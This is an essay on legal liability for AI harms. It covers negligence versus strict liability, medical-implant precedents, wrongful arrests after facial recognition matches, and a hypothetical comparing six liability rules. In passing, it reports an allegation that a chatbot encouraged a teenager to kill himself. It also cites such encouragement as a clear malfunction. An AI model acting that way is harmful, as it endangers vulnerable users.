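### Benefits and misuse that developers don't control

Ramakrishnan's strongest reason for limiting liability concerns benefits that a developer can't collect. Suppose a model's answers about medicines are worth $10 million a year to users, who pay the developer only $1 million for them. Some answers are misleading and cause $3 million of injuries. A filter costing $500,000 would cut the injuries to $1 million, so leaving it out would be negligent under the Hand formula. The table omits the developer's other costs.

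| Rule | Developer's result without the filter | Developer's result with the filter | Its most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Loses $2 million | Loses $500,000 | Stop answering |
| Negligence | Loses $1 million | Gains $500,000 | Answer, with the filter |
| Complete shield | Gains $1 million | Gains $500,000 | Answer, without the filter |

Under negligence, a developer that leaves out the filter owes only the $2 million of injuries that the filter would have prevented. Society gains $8.5 million from answers with the filter, $7 million from answers without it, and nothing if the developer stops answering. In this example, even a complete shield is better for society than strict liability, but negligence is best.

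With different numbers, strict liability can be the better rule. If the answers were worth only $1.2 million to users, society would lose $300,000 a year even with the filter, yet a developer liable only for negligence would still profit by offering them. Ramakrishnan cites a reply from Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, who would hold developers strictly liable and subsidise them for the benefits they create. He answers that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about a particular kind of answer. A subsidy for each useful capability might, but somebody would have to work out each one's value, and he thinks such a scheme is unlikely to become law.

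Misuse raises a similar problem. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches a beginner to program so well that he learns to break into digital wallets and steal from them. In a third, a university carelessly adapts a sound model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. It seems wrong to make the original developer pay in either case merely because it released the model. Some people in the industry go further and say that the developer of a general-purpose model should never pay for misuse. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, because a developer might have ignored a cheap way to detect the danger.

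These arguments support choosing a negligence rule over strict liability more than they support excusing negligent developers. If courts apply the negligence rule correctly, a careful developer already owes no damages. But courts make mistakes, and winning a lawsuit costs money, so even careful firms may hold back useful products. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges dismiss weak claims early by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. *Harlow* had a similar aim, but under Ramakrishnan's approach a judge would decide what the developer owed the plaintiff, not whether an earlier court had condemned the same conduct.

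He would limit strict liability but widen negligence law, making some claims easier. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself, the jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. Courts would also let people recover for some financial and emotional harms that negligence law now mostly excludes.

Ball is more worried about lawsuits. He thinks they could bring the growth of the software industry to "a dramatic halt", though he doubts that AI developers should keep all of software's traditional protection. In February 2025, he warned that judges might remove that protection without a legislative vote, and the ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* three months later suggests that his concern was reasonable.

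Ball's most ambitious proposal would replace many lawsuits with contracts. AI systems acting for the buyer and the seller would negotiate who pays for which harms, lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers that took part would receive a shield against tort claims. Customers would know in advance what they could recover. This could work well for two businesses that can bargain, but people outside the contract have not agreed to its terms. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the essay, adding that the developer could have invested in safety much more easily than a bystander. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but third parties without the right to sue would have little power to demand good terms.

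### What happened to medical devices

Ball observes that Covid vaccines, SpaceX rocket launches and mobile phone towers all had protection from liability. His examples show that innovation can flourish with such protection, but not that it would have failed without it. Galasso and Luo report that the older evidence mostly links greater liability to more innovation. Viscusi and Michael Moore found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research. Galasso and Luo found in a 2017 study that medical device patenting fell when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. A likely explanation is that liability makes safer products more valuable to invent.

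Medical implants were an exception. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, the much richer company that had supplied the polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Implants brought these suppliers little revenue, so many stopped selling materials to any implant maker.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured the effect by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants, whose failures could have reduced demand directly. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell among American firms relative to foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. That makes a loss of confidence among patients a less likely explanation.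 The suppliers' own patenting did not fall noticeably.

In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that took no part in designing or making medical implants. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo offer the recovery as an illustration, not a precise measure of the law's effect. They put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from injuries that patients avoided.

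Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen with AI, where a few large developers supply many small firms. If a medical start-up went bankrupt after injuring patients, the patients might sue the developer of the model it used, and the developer might then stop serving medical start-ups. This is the best evidence for some limit on developers' liability. But a language model can produce the dangerous advice itself, whereas DuPont sold a general-purpose material. DuPont's industry also routinely warned implant makers that suppliers were not responsible for testing implants.

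The closest equivalent to the 1998 law would protect a developer from liability for harm caused by a deployer's changes, but not for harm caused by the model's original behaviour. Neither the RISE Act nor Illinois's SB 3444 makes that distinction.

The 2024 study examined suits against device makers. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020 and found that defendants became about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a new product in the disputed category during major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average. Other firms in the category also slowed down, though by less.

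The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the number of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended. Firms did not slow their patenting, and the devices they introduced during and after litigation were safer. Some of the delay may occur because plaintiffs can sometimes use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective. If so, changing the rules of evidence might preserve more innovation than granting immunity, with less harm to injured people.

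These results are moderately reassuring about AI liability, but AI differs from medical devices in important ways. A company that sells dozens of devices may be able to tolerate a slowdown in one product category, but an AI developer's disputed category might be its only chatbot. Seven years is also a very long time in AI. On the other hand, regulators review many medical devices before sale. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over the most strictly reviewed devices dropped after the Supreme Court's 2008 preemption ruling in the catheter case. If Congress preempted claims against AI developers without requiring a comparable review, it would remove one safeguard without replacing it.

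Vaccines provide some evidence for a shield. Ramakrishnan cites research crediting protection from lawsuits with reviving the vaccine industry, encouraging research and steadying prices. But Congress also created a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, to compensate people injured by vaccines. A similar arrangement for AI would be easier to defend than a shield alone.

### Harms larger than the company

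An AI developer could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets can spend $50 million to reduce the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth $200 million to society, but it saves the company's owners only $20 million in expected losses, because they can't lose more than the company has. Even under strict liability, the owners would save money by not taking the precaution.

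Bankruptcy already limits what developers' owners can lose, which weakens the argument that developers need a shield against ruinous claims. Further protection would give developers even less reason to prevent the worst outcomes. SB 3444 would remove liability for negligence in the cases where the threat of damages is already weakest.

Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree about much of liability law, but neither would leave catastrophic risks to the courts alone. Ball thinks liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses, and he suggests that AI companies might eventually need collective insurance like the nuclear industry's. Ramakrishnan wants government or independent experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks before anything goes wrong.

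When a company becomes insolvent, claims can also shift to companies that had little control over the danger, as happened to DuPont. The most direct remedy would be to require small deployers to carry insurance. Patients would then be more likely to be compensated, and large suppliers would have less reason to leave a risky market.

### Constitutional rights and ordinary injuries

When judges grant qualified immunity, they weaken the protection of constitutional rights, which legislatures can't repeal by ordinary vote because those rights exist partly to restrain legislatures. But most claims against AI companies concern ordinary injuries. A developer whose chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of medicine for a child has not violated the Constitution, however careless it was, and states have long had wide power to change the rules for such claims. In this respect, a shield for AI companies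 needs less justification than qualified immunity does.

The injury can be just as serious, however, and the public gets less in return for leaving it uncompensated. The Court justified immunity as a way to protect the work government does for everyone. A company's products may also benefit the public, but the company can stop selling them whenever they become unprofitable.

Justice Kennedy, who joined the majority in *Wyatt*, warned in a concurrence that judges who create immunities limit a remedy that Congress enacted without mentioning any immunity. He was willing to import protections that the common law recognized in 1871, but not to extend *Harlow*'s policy reasoning to new defendants. His objection doesn't apply to a legislature that shields AI companies, because legislatures, unlike judges, have the authority to weigh costs and benefits.

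Legislators can also hold hearings, create a compensation fund, require insurance, or make the shield expire after five years unless they renew it, none of which judges can easily do. But a legislative vote doesn't guarantee a fair bargain. AI companies know that they would benefit from a shield and can pay lobbyists to ask for one, while most of the people who would lose from it don't yet know that a model will injure them.

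Kennedy also thought that the form of a protection mattered. He wrote that an immunity implies "that a wrong was committed, but that it cannot be redressed". But in the old torts closest to Wyatt's claim, the plaintiff had to prove that the defendant acted with malice and without good grounds, so a defendant who had behaved properly had committed no wrong. Legislators who worry about unclear standards for AI could follow that model by specifying what careful testing requires. A developer that met the standard would then win because it had been careful, whereas a shield for negligence could let a developer win even after admitting that it had been careless.

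## When officials act on the output of a company's AI

When a police officer arrests someone because a company's facial recognition product produced a wrong match, the officer may have qualified immunity, and the company may have a defence of its own. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that 15 people in the United States are known to have been arrested this way. The organisation represents some of them.

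Facial recognition software converts a face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates of stored photographs and lists the closest matches. Its score measures how similar two templates are, not the probability that they show the same person, as Robert Dillon's lawyers explain in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026). Florida's statewide system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Even if only one in a million photographs of strangers scored highly against a suspect's, a search of that system would return nearly forty of them. If the suspect isn't in the database, every photograph the software lists shows someone else.

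### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that he had spent part of the day with a woman he didn't know. When he dropped her off, she got into another car, and a man got out of it, robbed him at gunpoint and stole his car. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), Officer LaShauntia Oliver found video of a woman returning the victim's phone to a petrol station, and a colleague ran an image from the video through facial recognition software.

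The software listed 73 candidates. The colleague chose one, Porcha Woodruff, and two others approved his choice. The court record does not show how he made it. The picture was a low-quality screenshot, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The next day the victim picked Woodruff's photograph, an eight-year-old mugshot, from a lineup of six that another detective had prepared. He said he had spent hours with the woman. Oliver wrote a request for an arrest warrant, which a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved.

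Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February. She was eight months pregnant, and Oliver realised on seeing her that she couldn't be the woman in the video. Oliver told a superior and later the magistrate, but the warrant was still valid. Woodruff spent about ten hours in custody, where she had contractions, and the case against her did not end until 7 March.

Woodruff sued Oliver and the city. The city left the suit by agreement in 2024, and in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver without a trial. Because a signed warrant normally defeats a false arrest claim, Woodruff had to prove that Oliver had lied or left something out, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that an honest and complete warrant request would not have shown probable cause.

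Woodruff's lawyer pointed to three omissions: the age of the photograph, the pregnancy, and a tattoo that police records listed on her arm but Oliver had not seen on the woman in the video. Levy found no sign that Oliver had known about the pregnancy or the age of the photograph. Oliver had seen the record of the tattoo, and Levy thought leaving it out "may have been negligent". But a tattoo can be small, faded or out of view, and negligence wasn't enough.

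Woodruff also argued that the officer could have cleared her by driving fifteen minutes to her house. Levy answered that a court judges a warrant on what the officer's written statement contains, and that Woodruff had cited no law requiring an officer who knew of no evidence of innocence to investigate further. An officer can therefore lose the protection of a warrant by hiding what she knows, but not just by failing to investigate further. In a negligence suit against a company, a jury could consider both concealment and failure to investigate.

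Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but found no violation of Woodruff's rights, so she didn't need qualified immunity to reject the false arrest claim. She gave immunity as an additional ground for rejecting the malicious prosecution claim, because Woodruff had cited no similar case about an officer who failed to tell a prosecutor that a suspect was innocent. By the method of Schwartz's docket study, this suit would not count as one that immunity ended, and abolishing immunity would not have saved Woodruff's claims.

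The ACLU had offered the judge a better argument. Software picks the person in the database who looks most like the culprit, and police then place that person's photograph among pictures of roughly similar people. If the software is wrong, the innocent candidate is still likely to be the closest match to the face the witness remembers, so the witness's choice repeats the software's error and doesn't confirm the match. Levy found the ACLU's points about the technology compelling but did not decide the argument because Woodruff's lawyer had expressly declined to adopt it.

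In a footnote, she added that Oliver would probably have had immunity even if the argument had succeeded, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her. Detroit police had already wrongly arrested two men, in 2019 and 2020, after false matches and photo lineups. One of them, Robert Williams, spent about thirty hours in custody over a shoplifting he had nothing to do with. He sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. The two arrests had given the department plenty of warning by 2023, but its officers still had no warning in the legal sense, because a settlement creates no precedent.

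Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. An appeals court might not reach the ACLU's argument either, because Woodruff disowned it.

### Arrests with less evidence

In September 2023, a casino's facial recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. The police had no witness. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph. Richard Jager, a new police officer, phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that they could identify him by his fingerprints. Jager suggested that Killinger might be conspiring with someone at the office that issues licences.

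Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened. He said a match needed corroboration and he had none. He also said his department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses, and that he may have made hundreds of such arrests. Killinger alleges that the department has made thousands. The casino settled with Killinger, and in March 2026 a judge let him add the city as a defendant on a claim that it failed to train its officers.

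The claims in Dillon's suit, filed in June 2026, are still allegations. In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a young girl to leave with him. A sergeant photographed a screen playing the surveillance video. A patrol officer at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the face and emailed the result as a match, with the words "Similarity: 93%".

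Dillon, a crab fisherman, lived more than 300 miles away. When the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, telephoned him that day, Dillon said he had the wrong man and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell later arranged for the restaurant's manager to see a lineup. The manager picked Dillon but had not seen the man approach the girl. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later.

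*A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) describes evidence that Dillon's lawyers have since found. Three days after the match, an analyst at the same sheriff's office ran the picture through several programs and found no match. No one there compared the two results, and Dillon alleges that no one told Jacksonville Beach about the second. O'Connell asked for licence plate records and learned that cameras had not recorded Dillon's truck or motorcycle in the area around the time of the incident. He left this out of his warrant application. Dillon's lawyers put these facts in a proposed new complaint on 30 November. The city opposes it, and the judge had not ruled by 2 December.

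If this account is true, Dillon has a better claim than Woodruff, because O'Connell knew about the plate search. The search doesn't prove innocence, since a driver can miss the cameras or borrow a car. But a judge would have to consider it with the distance, the scar and the restaurant staff's statement that the culprit was a regular customer. The analyst's negative result may help Dillon less against O'Connell, who can hardly have hidden a result nobody told him about.

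A Kentucky ruling from November 2026 is the most encouraging for plaintiffs. Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective in Florence had him arrested for cheque fraud based only on a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit or grant the detective immunity at this stage. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

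Michigan and Kentucky belong to the same federal circuit, so Levy and Meredith worked under the same binding precedents. Their views are compatible if a lineup counts as corroboration. The ACLU argues that a lineup built around a match shouldn't count, and neither judge settled that question. Meredith's ruling does little to establish the law for other officers, because he is a trial judge. If the detective appeals and loses, the appeals court might create the precedent that Levy could not find.

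### How the blame moves

When police arrest an innocent woman after a false facial recognition match and a lineup, as happened in Detroit, each party can shift responsibility to another, and none may be held responsible.

1. The vendor answers that it sold a tool for producing leads. The company whose software led to the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, said that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required".
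2. The officer answers that she did corroborate the match, because a witness picked the same face.
3. The prosecutor and the magistrate approved the warrant on the facts the officer gave them, and they generally have absolute immunity for such decisions.
4. The city answers that it never told anyone to arrest people on a match alone. The victim then has to prove an unlawful custom or deliberate indifference under *Monell*.

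The city's rules affect both its own defense and the officer's. Reno had no policy on facial recognition, so Jager can say he followed the department's usual practice, but that same practice helps Killinger show that the city had a custom. According to Osorio, Florence's policy treated a match only as a lead. That makes it harder for the detective to call his reliance on the match reasonable and easier for the city to say that he acted against its policy.

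Jacksonville Beach's written order also calls matches "strictly investigative leads", but Dillon alleges that it lists no steps for checking them. Such a policy may protect a city from blame without preventing many arrests.

Vagle, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, argues that police can use AI to deflect blame. Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent more than five months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after a false facial recognition match. Police there admitted "a few errors", including reliance on a partner agency's AI tools, but did not apologise. Lipps has sued, alleging that police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Vagle goes too far when he suggests that using AI in good faith can shield a department from liability.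 An officer's sincerity has not been a defence since *Harlow*, and cities have no qualified immunity.

### When reliance is reasonable

Courts have decided few cases about officers who rely on software, but many about officers who rely on other people. *Qualified Immunity for "Just Following Orders"*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review's online forum, sorts these cases by whether the officer followed a superior's order, a lawyer's advice, a law or policy, or a court order. In each category, the officer is protected only if the reliance was reasonable given what the officer knew.

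In one case, two officers seized a pet raccoon on a superior's orders and received immunity because they had every reason to think he had a warrant or didn't need one. In another, an officer who drove a child to a safe house without knowing the details received immunity, but a colleague who knew the facts did not. When officers relied on legal advice, courts may ask how specific it was, how competent the lawyer was and whether the officers had supplied all the facts. Officers who gave a prosecutor a one-sided account could not rely on his approval.

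A face match is more like a colleague's report than an order or legal advice. Officers may also rely on such reports when doing so is reasonable. But an officer can ask a colleague how she knows, whereas a match score of 93% comes with no reasons. The questions about legal advice still apply fairly well. A court could ask whether the software's operator presented the result as a lead or an identification, how good the picture was, and whether the officer knew of anything that contradicted the match.

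Jager has a weak case on these questions. His sergeant's order and his department's custom count in his favour. The Supreme Court once gave immunity to marshals who took reporters into a private home, partly because a written policy provided for it and the law was undeveloped. But Jager was holding a licence that contradicted the match, so his position is closer to that of the officer who knew the facts about the child.

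Oliver's reliance was easier to defend because the victim claimed to have spent hours with the suspect, and most officers would have regarded the victim as independent evidence. That excuse should weaken as police learn how a false match can spoil a lineup, a problem Detroit's police chief publicly acknowledged in August 2023. However, the Supreme Court held in 1984 that an official doesn't lose the immunity merely by breaking a departmental rule, so Detroit's new policy can't substitute for the missing precedent.

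### What protects the vendor

A company that sells software to police would struggle to claim qualified immunity after *Richardson*, though *Filarsky* might protect an outside analyst who works alongside a city's detectives. Companies that work for the federal government have two other defences.

The older one comes from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for doing what the government told it to, if the government had the power to authorise the work.

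*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned the design of a Marine helicopter that crashed into the sea. Its co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law displaces a state-law design claim if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition is meant to stop suppliers from gaining by keeping quiet. But it covers only known dangers, and the RISE Act's deadline for reporting failures has the same weakness.

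Suppose a federal agency orders face-matching software. After studying the vendor's tests, the agency specifies that the software must list everyone who scores above a threshold of 80. The vendor complies and discloses that this threshold produces many false matches. In courts that apply *Boyle* outside the military, a person the software misidentified would probably lose a claim against the vendor that the threshold was badly chosen. The vendor would lose the *Boyle* defence if it had concealed the test results, or if the agency had bought the standard product with the vendor's own threshold.

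Two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 kept these defences narrow. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, immigration detainees in Colorado accused a private detention company of forcing them to clean without pay under threat of solitary confinement. The company argued that the government had authorised its practices. It lost on that point and appealed before trial, but the Court held that it had to wait for the final judgment. A contractor that stays within valid government authority has done nothing unlawful, so *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Unlike officials, contractors that rely on it therefore can't bring interlocutory appeals.

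*Hencely v. Fluor* arose from a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, and a wounded soldier, Winston Hencely, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. An appeals court held that the suit would interfere with the military's conduct of war. The Supreme Court revived the suit because the military had not ordered or authorised the lapses he complained of. An AI vendor that ignored an agency's instructions could likewise expect a suit against it to be allowed to proceed.

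Most police forces belong to cities, counties and states, so these federal defences usually won't help the companies that supply them. These vendors depend more on ordinary tort law, which already favours them because a wrongly arrested person's losses are often only emotional and financial. A vendor can also blame an officer who ignored its warning. These obstacles may explain why the plaintiff in *Williams v. City of Detroit* (2024) sued only the city, its police chief and a detective, and why the original complaint in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* named a city, two sheriffs and two officers but no software company.

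But a warning isn't always a complete defense. The officer who forwarded Dillon's result pasted in the score without any caution about its meaning. A plaintiff could challenge the product's design, arguing that a careful developer would expect this and print the caution beside every score, which would cost almost nothing.

### What is left for the person arrested

| Person arrested | Evidence besides the match | Result by early December 2026 |
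|---|---|---|
| Williams, Detroit | A photo lineup | The city paid $300,000 and changed its rules |
| Woodruff, Detroit | A photo lineup with the victim | She lost against the officer; the city had left the suit |
| Killinger, Reno | None, and his documents contradicted it | The casino settled; a judge let him add the city |
| Dillon, Jacksonville Beach | A lineup with a manager who had not seen the approach, he alleges | No ruling on his proposed new complaint |
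| Osorio, Florence | None, he alleges | The suit goes on, without immunity for the detective so far |

Settlement has worked better for plaintiffs than judgment so far. Williams's case shows that a city may pay even though no court has ruled against it. Detroit offered to settle with Woodruff too, but they didn't reach an agreement and she then lost, which shows the risk of holding out when the law is unsettled.

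Winning a judgment against the city is harder. Williams's suit blamed Detroit's inadequate policies, poor training and suggestive lineups, according to the ACLU of Michigan. Dillon lists earlier wrongful arrests across the country to show that police had been warned, but most of his examples come from other cities, which may not satisfy *Connick*. A small police force might never make enough false arrests to establish a pattern.

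Williams's settlement may matter most for the arrests it prevents. Detroit police must now find independent evidence beyond a facial recognition match and a lineup before seeking a warrant. Indiana has a similar rule, and at least twenty jurisdictions ban police from using facial recognition, according to Dillon's complaint. Detroit's rule would have required Oliver to look further before seeking Woodruff's arrest, and police already had a lead. They had caught a man driving the stolen car, and he had told them that the woman in the picture was called Trinidad and was one of his Facebook friends.

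## One AI injury under six liability rules

The facial recognition suits differ in their evidence, defendants and courts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the liability rule. This section instead applies six rules to one invented case, changing only the rule each time.

Suppose a developer called Northlake sells an AI system that water companies use to set the dose of treatment chemicals. Each year there is a 4% chance that the system orders a dangerous dose and injures 1,000 people. Each injured person, including a woman named Elena, loses $400,000 in medical costs and earnings, so the total harm is $400 million. Northlake could cut the chance to 1% by spending $8 million a year on a safeguard, a team of engineers who check unusual orders before they take effect. The water companies are not careless.

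Without the safeguard, the expected harm is 4% of $400 million, or $16 million a year. The safeguard reduces this to $4 million. Because it costs $8 million and prevents $12 million of expected harm, leaving it out is negligent under the Hand formula. Whether Northlake buys the safeguard depends on how much of the harm Northlake expects to pay for.

### The share of harms that end in payment

Some injured people never find out what hurt them, some can't find a lawyer, and some lose for lack of evidence. Let q be the share of harms that end in payment.

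Under negligence, Northlake expects to pay 16q million dollars a year if it leaves the safeguard out. If it installs the safeguard, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, even for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability it expects to pay 16q million without the safeguard and 4q million with it. The safeguard is worth buying when it saves the firm more than it costs:

- negligence: 16q > 8, so q must exceed 0.5
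- strict liability: 12q > 8, so q must exceed 0.67

The first line assumes that if Northlake is careless, it pays for every accident, including the one in four that would have happened anyway. That is realistic for a single disaster, because a plaintiff only has to show that the carelessness probably caused the harm, and here there is a three in four chance that it did.

At the same q, negligence gives the firm more reason to take care than strict liability does. But q is probably higher under strict liability, since plaintiffs should win more often when they don't have to prove carelessness. If q were 0.45 under negligence and 0.7 under strict liability, the safeguard would save Northlake $7.2 million under the first rule and $8.4 million under the second, so only strict liability would lead Northlake to buy it.

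### Negligence

Assume that q is 0.7 under negligence. The safeguard then saves Northlake $11.2 million a year, and it buys it.

If Northlake had left the safeguard out, Elena would have a 70% chance of recovering her losses, minus her lawyer's share. If Northlake had installed it and an accident happened anyway, she would get nothing, because the firm had been careful. So even a negligence rule that works perfectly leaves the victims of the remaining accidents uncompensated.

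When plaintiffs must prove carelessness, their lawyers have a reason to look for it. Ramakrishnan points to the suit over Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. His family's complaint alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Under strict liability, a lawyer would have less need to find out who is right, though evidence of bad conduct could still bring punitive damages. Under either rule, a settlement can keep the documents private.

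### A precedent requirement

Suppose a legislature protects Northlake unless a court has already held a developer liable for a closely similar failure, much as the "clearly established" test protects officials. If q falls to 0.2, the safeguard saves only $3.2 million and Northlake leaves it out. Elena is among the first victims of this kind of failure, so she gets nothing. If the judge dismisses her suit before discovery because there is no precedent, she never sees Northlake's test results.

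This rule could start to work after a court has ruled against one developer, because q could then return to 0.7 and Northlake would install the safeguard. But at 4% a year, Northlake's first accident would take 25 years on average. With ten such developers, the first accident would take about three years, though a court would have to find their systems similar enough for a ruling against one to apply to the others. Somebody would also have to pay for the first suit, knowing that it could only help later victims.

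### Immunity for publishing a protocol

The third rule, which resembles the RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444, makes Northlake immune if it publishes a safety protocol and isn't reckless. If victims could prove recklessness after one accident in ten, the safeguard would save Northlake $1.6 million. Northlake publishes the protocol but leaves out the safeguard, and Elena probably gets no compensation.

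That low figure depends on what Northlake wrote down. If its engineers had estimated the 4% and the 1%, and its managers had refused to spend the $8 million, Elena's lawyer would have good evidence of recklessness and q could rise above 0.5. If nobody had made the estimate, the lawyer would have much less evidence, so this rule, like the RISE Act, favours firms that don't look for dangers. The rule does make one document public before anyone gets hurt, but the test results reach a court only if a judge finds the claim of recklessness plausible enough for discovery.

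### Blanket immunity and Section 230

The best-known broad immunity for a technology industry is Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996. It lets an injured person sue whoever wrote a post, but not the website that hosts it. The reason is that a host earns very little from any one user, so without protection it would usually delete a risky post instead of paying to defend it (Ardia 2010, *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels*).

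The statute has protected websites less fully than its reputation suggests. Ardia examined 184 decisions from its first thirteen years and found that more than a third of the claims survived the defence. Courts took nearly a year on average to rule on it. The Internet Association (2020), a trade group for internet companies, later reviewed more than 500 decisions and found that Section 230 was the main basis for the ruling in only 42%. The group had an interest in making the protection look modest, but its finding is consistent with Ardia's. Neither count includes suits that the statute deterred people from filing.

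Courts have since narrowed the protection where a company's own software chooses what people see. Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* describes the case of a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok had allegedly recommended to her. In 2024 an appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them. Some cases now reach juries. In June 2026 Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out a verdict against it and Google for harming a young woman's mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms.

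In August 2026 another appeals court weakened Section 230's protection against trials. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the court called the statute a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Meta therefore couldn't appeal before trial, although an official claiming qualified immunity could have. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the statute's main benefit was quick dismissal of bad suits. Cope (2026) makes the same complaint in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and expects both small and large services to suffer. The concern about small services is reasonable, because a year of legal fees can matter more to them than the eventual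 ruling.

If Congress gave Northlake complete immunity for whatever its system does, q would be zero. The safeguard would save the firm nothing in damages, and a court would dismiss Elena's suit at the pleading stage. Someone defamed on a website can at least try to find and sue the writer. Elena would be worse off, because no other person chose the dose that hurt her and the water company was careful.

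### A no-fault fund and childhood vaccines

In 1986, Congress created the vaccine injury fund and protected manufacturers from most suits. An injured person files a petition against the government, and court-appointed officials called special masters decide it. The petitioner doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. According to PolicyRisk's *Fresh Batch of Vaccine Injury Claims Hits Federal List*, petitioners have to prove that the vaccine caused the injury only if the injury is missing from an official table or appeared outside the times listed there.

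The tax that pays for the awards starts at $0.75 a dose. PolicyRisk lists the main limits: at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, a $250,000 death benefit, and a deadline of three years from the first symptoms. The fund also covers medical costs, lost earnings and lawyers' fees.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2026), which runs the programme, has counted 30,096 petitions since 1988. Of the 26,670 decided, 13,310 led to compensation and 13,360 were dismissed. The programme has paid about $5.6 billion, or roughly $420,000 for each successful petition. People who filed between 2006 and 2024 did better, winning 74% of the petitions the court has decided.

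A compensation fund can also pay very few claimants. The same agency runs a separate programme for injuries from emergency medical products, including Covid vaccines. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that by June 2026 people had filed 14,760 claims and officials had decided 8,004. Officials found 149 eligible for compensation, fewer than 2% of those decided, and had paid 90. Many of the other claims may have been weak or incomplete, so the two programmes' success rates are not directly comparable. Still, a legislature that promised AI victims "a compensation fund" could create one like either programme.

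Under a fund with the vaccine programme's terms, Elena would recover most of her losses without proving that Northlake was careless. But a flat tax costs Northlake the same whether or not it installs the safeguard, so the tax gives the firm no reason to install it. The vaccine tax doesn't need to vary with each manufacturer's care because regulators review vaccines before sale. To give Northlake a reason to install the safeguard, the levy would have to fall by more than $8 million when it does. A levy equal to the expected harm would fall by $12 million, from $16 million to $4 million, which is enough. Someone would have to estimate those figures, though, and Northlake would know more about them than the fund's administrators.

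The fund would determine whether the AI system injured Elena but would not investigate why nobody stopped it, so few facts about Northlake's conduct would come out. The law would therefore need to give officials or researchers another way to obtain the firm's records.

### Strict liability with insurance and a cap

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The act caps what the industry owes after an accident. In return, reactor owners must accept all liability for damages that courts award to the public and give up most of their legal defences (Congressional Research Service, 2018). A neighbour of a damaged plant therefore doesn't have to work out which supplier was to blame.

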